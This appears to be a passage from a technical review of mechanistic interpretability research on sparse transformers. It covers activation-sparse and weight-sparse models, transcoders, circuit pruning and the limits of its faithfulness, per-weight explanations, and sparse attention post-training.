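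Mixture-of-experts models reduce this drawback by dividing a layer into many small networks, called experts, and using a router to choose a few for each token. In an extreme version, studied in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026), each expert is a single neuron without a nonlinearity. At sizes up to 4 billion parameters, transformers with these highly sparse layers predicted web text about as well as or better than transformers with other feed-forward layers that used the same amount of computation. But Schug studied interpretability only in a four-layer model trained on children's stories, and mostly by comparing which groups of neurons were active together.

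Limiting the residual stream itself seems to hurt performance more. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) kept only the 64 largest values in each layer's output, except in the last two layers. In their largest model, with 24 layers and a 2,048-dimensional stream, perplexity rose from 9.33 to 11.63 (lower is better). Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 64% to 33%, not far above guessing. They describe the loss of performance as minor, which is hard to reconcile with that result. The Sparse Transformer, by contrast, keeps its stream dense.

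### Predictions from a dozen neurons

Korznikov and colleagues then looked for small circuits behind single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. They ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and searched for a small set that preserved it when they set all the others to zero. Eleven neurons kept about 95% of the original probability.

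Some of the eleven neurons respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", some respond to a hungry character, and some directly promote "eat". When the researchers set the hunger neuron to minus five times its normal activation, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. This supports the neuron's label, although a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative in normal operation.

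Fourteen of 15 further predictions also had circuits of at most 50 neurons that kept 95% of the original probability. The median size was 12. But keeping a prediction with a few neurons is different from finding everything that produces it, as the results of removing the circuits show:

| Predicted word | Neurons needed to keep 95% of the probability | Probability left after removing only those neurons |
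|---|---|---|
| "better" | 10 | 4% |
| "eat" | 11 | 20% |
| "treasure" | 12 | 61% |
| "mirror" | 3 | 91% |

The last column is also relative to the original probability. The ten neurons for "better" are sufficient and nearly indispensable, while the three for "mirror" are sufficient but hardly necessary. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that redundant pathways support the same word. In such cases, the circuit is one of several possible explanations.

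Twelve neurons is few even for this model, where up to 40 are active on each token across the five layers. However, the circuits include only neurons, while the attention heads keep working normally. The score also doesn't subtract what the model could predict with no feed-forward neurons, whereas Arora and colleagues' faithfulness score for Llama does. Without that baseline, or matching circuits from the dense models, it is hard to tell how much of the circuits' small size comes from sparsity.

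### Looking for known neurons

In the Sparse Transformer, each feed-forward output is a sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron. This also makes it possible to test whether an autoencoder or a transcoder finds these vectors, which can't be done in ordinary language models. Korznikov and colleagues trained both on the middle layer, giving each 8,192 units with eight active at a time, the same as the layer itself. For every neuron, they found the learned unit with the most similar output vector, then averaged the similarities.

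The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder, or angles of about 45 and 62 degrees. For comparison, the best match among 8,192 random directions in this space would have a similarity of around 0.24. The transcoder also reproduced the layer's output more accurately, with a normalised error of about 1% compared with 4%. It still did better than the autoencoder with four or 16 active units and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity, each tested from three random starts.

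An autoencoder receives the output it has to rebuild. The neurons' true vectors would rebuild it perfectly, but other sets of vectors can apparently do it quite well too. A transcoder has to predict from the layer's input which units should be active, which probably rules out many of these alternatives. This explanation, from Korznikov and colleagues, fits the results under all the settings they tried.

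This is good evidence for preferring transcoders for finding what a layer computes. But the layer had the form a transcoder assumes, and the number of units was known. Even then, a transcoder with an error of only 1% had an average mismatch of 45 degrees, so a transcoder that imitates a layer almost perfectly may still describe it in terms of the wrong units. Rarely active neurons may account for some of the mismatch, because they contribute little to the error.

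In ordinary models, transcoders seem to recover some of the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, looking for features whose input and output vectors both closely matched those of a single neuron. Such features accounted for around half of all feature activity in late layers but were much rarer in early ones. They also tended to reappear, more reliably than other features, when the researchers retrained a transcoder from another random start. Some of the less stable features may be artefacts of training, and others could be real features in superposition that transcoders can't reliably find.

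### Compressing a sparse layer

Under the stronger form of the superposition hypothesis, a dense network is a compressed version of a larger, sparser one. To create such a case, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons, with no limit on activity, to reproduce the outputs of the 8,192-neuron sparse layer. The dense layer's normalised error was 7.8%.

To see how the two layers correspond, the researchers measured how active each dense neuron was, on average, when a given sparse neuron was active. For each sparse neuron, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of this activity. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its total from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron, for example, combined four sparse neurons that help predict body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

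The difference between 20 and 150 follows almost entirely from the layer sizes, so it is not by itself a sign of superposition. If 8,192 sparse neurons each connect to 20 dense ones, there are 163,840 connections, or 160 per dense neuron. The more informative result is that each sparse neuron mostly uses only 20 of the 1,024 dense neurons. This is closer to the moderate sharing in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's toy network than to a code spread over the whole layer.

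Sparse neurons that were often active together also had more similar patterns of dense neurons. Korznikov and colleagues compare this to absorption in autoencoders. But the method partly guarantees the result, since the averages for two sparse neurons that are active on the same tokens come from the same dense activations.

The weights provide stronger evidence that a dense neuron is partly a mixture of sparse ones. For each dense neuron, the researchers averaged the vectors of the sparse neurons it drew on, giving more weight to those more closely connected to it. This average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the dense neuron's own vector, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the neurons. The result held for both input and output vectors. However, a similarity of 0.60 accounts for only about a third of the dense neuron's squared vector length.

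The experiment shows that a dense layer can approximate a wider sparse layer learned from text by using neurons that each serve several unrelated functions. This goes beyond toy models whose features were chosen by researchers. The experiment can't show that dense language models arise in this way, because the researchers trained the dense layer to imitate the sparse one and gave it too few neurons to represent each original neuron separately. In ordinary training, a dense layer only has to help predict the next token, so it might learn different features or a different algorithm.

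A more direct test could use Korznikov and colleagues' dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer, which learned from the same stories as the sparse model and reached the same loss without being trained to imitate it. If its neurons turned out to be similar mixtures of the sparse model's neurons, that would be much better evidence for the compression account. The comparison would be difficult because the two models may arrange their residual streams differently.

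A control that keeps only the 1,024 most useful neurons of the sparse layer would also help in the distillation experiment. If its error were well above 7.8%, the dense layer would have benefited from sharing neurons.

### Larger models and ordinary attention

Children's stories have a small vocabulary and simple plots, and a five-layer model can learn only a limited range of features from them. Korznikov and colleagues note that abstract reasoning and knowledge of the world are beyond such a model. More varied text would contain many more rare features, and by Bricken and colleagues' argument, a model trained on it would have more shared neurons.

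Evidence from larger mixture-of-experts models is encouraging but indirect. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested 58 concepts in 12 language models, looking for the single neuron that best indicated each concept. Neurons in mixture-of-experts models indicated the concepts better than those in dense models, especially when the router chose a smaller share of the experts. However, Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any expert in any layer, which gave these models more chances to succeed. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted.

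Sparse routing can make a feed-forward layer's output harder to read. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) scored how readable the individual output coordinates were in 19-layer models. A dense model scored 0.375, and a standard mixture of experts, where all experts write to the same coordinates, scored 0.268. The score rose to 0.523 when each expert could write to only one coordinate of its own. These are coordinates of the residual stream rather than neurons, so the result doesn't contradict Herbst and colleagues, but it suggests that neurons with clear meanings can still produce outputs that are hard to read.

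The Sparse Transformer's attention layers have no such constraint, and Korznikov and colleagues did not examine whether the heads share work. A neuron may have a clear meaning even if the heads that supply its input do not. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that further training can reduce attention's connections to about 0.4% of the original number, in models of up to 7 billion parameters, without raising the loss. Ordinary attention therefore seems to use far more connections than it needs. But having fewer connections between tokens doesn't guarantee that each head performs only one computation.

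## Transformers trained with few nonzero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, in both attention and feed-forward layers. This limits the model's connections, whereas the Sparse Transformer limits how many neurons are active at once.

### Keeping only the largest weights

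Training starts from a dense model similar to GPT-2. After every step, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps falls over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Weights at zero still receive updates, so a weight can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough. The limit also covers biases and token embeddings. A milder limit allows no more than a quarter of the activations to be nonzero at most points in the model.

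Spreading a concept over many units uses more nonzero weights, which these models have few of. Suppose the outputs of five neurons depend on whether a token is inside a string. The neurons need five weights to read this from one residual channel (a single coordinate of the residual stream), but may need 50 if it is spread over ten channels, which leaves 45 fewer weights for everything else. The same reasoning applies to the query, key and value weights of attention heads.

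The limit on nonzero weights also makes the coordinates of the residual stream matter, which they don't in an ordinary transformer. Rotating the stream would turn most of the zeros into nonzero weights, so training favours features that line up with single channels.

*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes another advantage of weight sparsity, which guarantees that units have few connections and that none of these are interference weights (weights that connect features only because their directions overlap). But the guarantee assumes that the neurons and channels are themselves the features. If a channel still carries two unrelated features, its connections mix them too.

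### Pruning a model down to one task

The models learned from Python code generated by versions of GPT-4. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with `.add` if the variable is a set and `+=` if it is a string.

For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, single query, key or value dimensions of a head (attention channels), and the points where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The pruning algorithm replaces the activation $x_i$ of each node with

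$$m_i\,x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar x_i,$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the node's average activation over the training text and the mask $m_i$ is 0 or 1. A node with a mask of 0 stays at its average on every token and no longer carries information. The algorithm learns the masks by minimising the loss on the task plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

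To test whether sparsity helps, Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted Python code equally well. At any given task loss, the circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller. The circuits were also necessary, since the model did much worse when the researchers removed only the circuit.

They measure circuit size by the number of edges, which partly explains the result, since sparse models have fewer connections by design. In a dense model, 20 channels feeding 20 neurons have 400 edges, while the same 40 nodes in a sparse model might have 30. A circuit with fewer edges is easier to follow, but having 16 times fewer edges doesn't mean it has 16 times fewer units to understand.

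Making a model of fixed size sparser led to smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same led to smaller circuits and better predictions. A wider model has fewer nonzero weights per neuron and more possible positions for them.

### Closing a string

Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose tasks that looked simple, so these circuits are probably clearer than most. The simplest is the one that closes strings. It works in four steps:

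1. The embedding of an opening single quote writes to one residual channel, and that of an opening double quote writes to another.
2. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer combine these channels into two new signals. The first is positive for either kind of quote. The second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. A head in a later attention layer uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. It therefore attends from the end of the string to the opening quote and copies the quote's type.
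4. The sign of the copied value determines which closing quote the model predicts.

Suppose the opening quote gets an attention score of 6 and each of 20 other tokens gets 0. The softmax gives the quote $e^6/(e^6+20)$ of the attention, or about 95%. If the quote's value is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote, and the other tokens have values near zero, the head outputs about 0.95 or −0.95.

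The head uses only one query-key channel and one value channel for this task. Its query hardly depends on the text, and holding it constant across all the training text raised the loss by only 0.000026. The circuit from the embeddings to the output has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and performs the task almost perfectly.

This circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that its two neurons and two attention channels have in the complete model, so the same units may do other things on other text. When the researchers checked the nodes on all kinds of Python code, some had a single meaning and others did not. Heads in these models typically have 16 dimensions, so a head could close strings with one pair of channels and do something unrelated with another. Explaining a circuit by its channels therefore doesn't require the whole head to have a single meaning.

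### Counting brackets

In the second task, the model must predict whether a row ends with `]` or `]]`, depending on whether the row belongs to a flat or a nested list. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, which a head in an early attention layer combines into one value. This head attends about equally to every token, so it outputs the average of that value over the text so far, which serves as an estimate of how deeply the list is nested. A head in a later layer uses the estimate as its query, and the softmax acts as a threshold, so the head attends to the list only if the estimate is high enough. The model then predicts `]]`.

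An average over tokens depends on the length of the text as well as the number of opening brackets. Two brackets among 20 tokens give the same average as one among ten, and two among 100 give an average one fifth as large. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to misclassify long nested lists as flat. The complete, unpruned model did so, as did dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues could also make the model close a flat list with `]]` by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

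These predictions support the explanation better than the circuit's small size does, because they concern text that the researchers didn't use to find the circuit. The dense models' failure suggests that they also rely on some kind of average, but it doesn't show that they have the same circuit.

The description is simpler than the circuit that pruning found because Gao and colleagues left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons and rescaled two activations to compensate. They checked that most of what they removed was redundant, but rescaling can hide superposition. They could only partly explain the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. Concepts in the sparse models are often still spread over several nodes that also serve other tasks, though much less than in dense models. They think a little superposition may be useful even under a tight limit on weights,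 or that much wider models may be able to avoid it.

### The cost of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability, mainly because graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits specialised for this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. These faster circuits are poorly suited to weights scattered irregularly through a matrix. Many neurons also become permanently inactive during training.

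Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. Better software could make training more efficient, but Gao and colleagues argue that irregular sparsity will never be as efficient as dense computation, even on specialised chips. They don't expect to train frontier models this way, but they hope to build interpretable models up to about the level of GPT-3 and to look for the same kinds of circuit in larger dense models.

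### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with a series of bridges, one before each attention and feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse. Training rewards accurate translation and good predictions when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other. The training includes only computations that switch models once, because the number of combinations doubles with every layer.

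A researcher can then change one understandable channel in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense model. In the first of two tests, a string began with a double quote, and the researchers set the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value for a single quote. The translated change made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In the second, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line should end in a colon, as after `while True`. The dense model became more likely to predict a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

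The tests show that the bridges can find directions in the dense model that affect the expected behaviour. But a direction can have the right effect even if the two models compute the behaviour differently. The researchers call these results preliminary. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes two ways forward, extracting sparse circuits from dense models and developing more efficient training methods. Training a sparse model limited to one important subject, such as deception, might be practical even when the dense model is large.

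### Small circuits that the model does not use

The pruning algorithm tries many combinations of nodes and keeps one that gives the right answers, so it can find a circuit that works by itself but doesn't do the same job in the complete model. Earlier work showed that even a network with random weights can perform well on vision tasks if the parts to keep are chosen well.

In February 2026, a researcher replicated the main experiment on short stories in English and tested for this problem. The model had three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a full stop or a question mark. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The replication measured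 circuit size in nodes, so the advantage of sparse models doesn't come only from counting edges. The circuits looked interpretable, but they failed four tests of faithfulness.

The researcher changed the first task so that the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. A sentence like "when Leo went home, is" makes no sense, and the model had no reason to learn this rule. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The circuit for the real task needed only about ten nodes, but the nonsense circuit was still small enough that someone could mistake it for an explanation.

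In the complete model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit uses this head but contains none of its query or key channels, so it omits how the model finds the name, and the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value channels respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

Pruning changed what some nodes represented. One node was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the complete one. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. In the complete model, its activation at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question, so it could not have helped there in the way the circuit suggested.

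A pruned circuit can generalise differently from the full model. If the names in the two-name task always have opposite genders, a circuit can either match the pronoun to the first name or choose the pronoun that doesn't match the second. The second method always fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender ones, so it can't have relied mainly on the second method. The researcher pruned it 100 times using only opposite-gender prompts. Of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss, many gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

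Normalisation explains part of the problem. Suppose the complete model's final vector has length 100 and a component of 10 towards the right answer, while a pruned circuit's final vector has length 5 and a component of 1. The circuit has kept a tenth of the original signal, but after both vectors are rescaled to the same length, its signal is twice as strong as the complete model's. When the researcher fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They also generalised better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so this change isn't a complete solution.

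Unlike the original, the replication set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average value, because this usually gave smaller circuits. The researcher later thought averages might have been more faithful, although the pronoun circuits would then have had around 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues had already warned that using averages is an imperfect test. Their circuits did not fully pass a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which replaces the activation of a supposedly irrelevant node with its value on other text.

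These faults in the pruning don't show that training with sparse weights is a mistake. A model can have simple internal mechanisms even if the pruning algorithm picks out the wrong nodes. But the 16-fold difference, an average over 20 tasks, also depends on pruning, and it lacks the independent support that the bracket circuit has from the mistakes it predicted.

### Testing circuits with random and adversarial removals

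In a discussion of the replication, another researcher suggested a remedy that VPD already uses in training: delete random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or the subset that an adversary finds most damaging, rather than all of them at once. The circuit has to give the right answer in every case. As in the tests of VPD, the adversary must choose the same subset for a whole batch of texts.

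The nonsense circuit would fail the test because one permitted choice is to delete nothing, and the complete model doesn't predict "is" after a male name. The test would also catch circuits that depend on deleting many nodes whose effects happen to cancel. It might not catch the wrong solution to the two-name task, since both solutions are correct on every prompt used for pruning. Telling them apart requires prompts that include two names of the same gender.

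The replication's author recommended finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning so that circuits score well on it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. If they do, the case for sparse training will be much stronger. The researcher who proposed the remedy suspected that recent work on circuits of ordinary neurons has the same weakness, but had not verified this.

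### Describing one weight at a time

Changing a single weight and leaving the rest of the model intact also avoids the problems of pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most on text like its training data. A language model then wrote 100 candidate rules, as short programs, for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`".

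To score a rule $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight present only where the rule $f$ applies. The rule's score is the smaller of $\text{recovery}(f)$ and $1 - \text{recovery}(\text{not } f)$, where "not $f$" is the opposite rule. Suppose removing a weight adds 0.0004 to the loss. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.00004, and restoring it only everywhere else reduces the increase to 0.00036, the score is 0.9. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of all tokens.

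Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero weights from the feed-forward layers of four models: a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from the February replication, and Pythia-70M, an ordinary language model.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
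| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the most trustworthy because a weight counts only if its average score is clearly high, not just its score on one lucky sample. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12–31%, which doesn't match any column. The sparse models did better at every threshold and with all four language models that wrote rules, although the choice of language model changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points. Weights with large effects were easier to describe, and in the sparse models about a quarter of them passed the strictest test.

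The fairest comparison is between the two story models, because they have the same architecture. But about 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero, so the dense model has about 50 times as many nonzero weights. Removing a single weight from the dense model usually has a tiny effect that is hard to distinguish from noise. The comparison therefore shows that single weights are better units of explanation in sparse models, though a dense model might be easier to explain with other units.

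Individual weights can also show details of a neuron's computation that its label leaves out. One neuron in the Python model seemed simply to detect numbers, but different weights among its nine nonzero input weights mattered for numbers with one, two or three digits. In the sparse story model, a neuron responded to verbs of speech such as "whispered". Of its 20 most influential input weights, six respond to such verbs, and three exclude similar verbs by suppressing the neuron on verbs of thinking such as "believed".

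At least 85% of the nonzero weights in both sparse models failed the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's conclusion that most of the parameters are interpretable depends on counting the zeros, which need no explanation. Some weights may have failed because the rules are simple and use only a few nearby tokens, without referring to meaning. For one weight involved in closing strings, the best rule scored −0.98 when it could use only the current token and 0.83 when it could also use tokens up to eight positions back. Even a perfect rule would describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

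### Sparse weights without training from scratch

If training a sparse model takes too much compute, one could start from a trained dense model. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones, $W \approx AB$. This creates new units between $A$ and $B$, each with only a few connections on either side. The method chooses the nonzero entries so that the product's output stays close to the original matrix's on a small sample of text.

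They applied this to one feed-forward matrix in each of several models, including Qwen3.5-27B, which is far larger than any weight-sparse model that Gao and colleagues trained. When the replacements were equally accurate, their circuits needed fewer edges than circuits made from transcoder features. Some of this advantage arises simply because each transcoder feature normally connects to every coordinate.

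Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small at once. The combined errors raised the loss to 3.90, and further training of the nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44. A model with the same number of nonzero weights, trained from scratch by Gao and colleagues' method, had a loss of 3.45. Yan and colleagues used under 1% as much text, not counting GPT-2's original training text. But about a third of the weights in both models were nonzero, compared with one in 1,000 in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

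Making a dense model's connections sparse also leaves its residual stream as it was. The stream's coordinates have no special meaning in GPT-2, so a unit that writes to only a few of them isn't necessarily easier to understand. Training a sparse model from scratch can give the coordinates clear meanings.

The results in *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) suggest that removing weights from a finished model doesn't by itself reorganise its computation. Pruning 70% or 90% of the weights in a trained vision transformer gave circuits with about three or nine times fewer weights, respectively. That is roughly the reduction expected if pruning removes weights evenly inside and outside the circuits. At equal fidelity, the pruned models' circuits contained a slightly larger share of the nodes than the original's, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. However, vision models may behave differently from language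 models, and 90% sparsity is mild compared with that of transformers trained with few nonzero weights.

### Making a trained model's attention sparse

Training a finished model further may reorganise it more. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, left the weights dense and reduced the number of connections between tokens. They gave every head a gate for each pair of positions, as the gated attention block does:

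$$\tilde A_{ts} = g_{ts}\,A_{ts}, \qquad P(g_{ts} = 1) = \sigma(q_t \cdot k_s).$$

The gate $g_{ts}$ is either 0 or 1. The function $\sigma$ turns the dot product of the head's existing query $q_t$ and key $k_s$ into the probability that the gate is open. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a fixed limit.

In GPT-2, 0.22% of the connections remained, or fewer than ten per head in a passage of 64 tokens. In OLMo-7B, 0.44% remained. Accuracy fell slightly, since the limits allowed the loss to rise from 3.48 to 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 in OLMo.

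The researchers then looked for the heads needed to copy the next letter of a repeated sequence. Explaining 90% of the model's preference for the right letter took 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and nine in the sparse version. Across several other tasks and both models, circuits in the sparse versions had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections than those in the originals. Sparse attention also simplified attribution graphs. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model.

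These circuits explain the retrained model, which may work differently from the original. The heads also keep their dense weights, so a head with few connections can still carry several kinds of information. But if nine heads can do nearly all the copying that 61 did, at almost the same overall loss, a shortage of heads probably didn't force the original model to spread copying so widely. Draye and colleagues did not test whether the nine heads do other jobs on other text.
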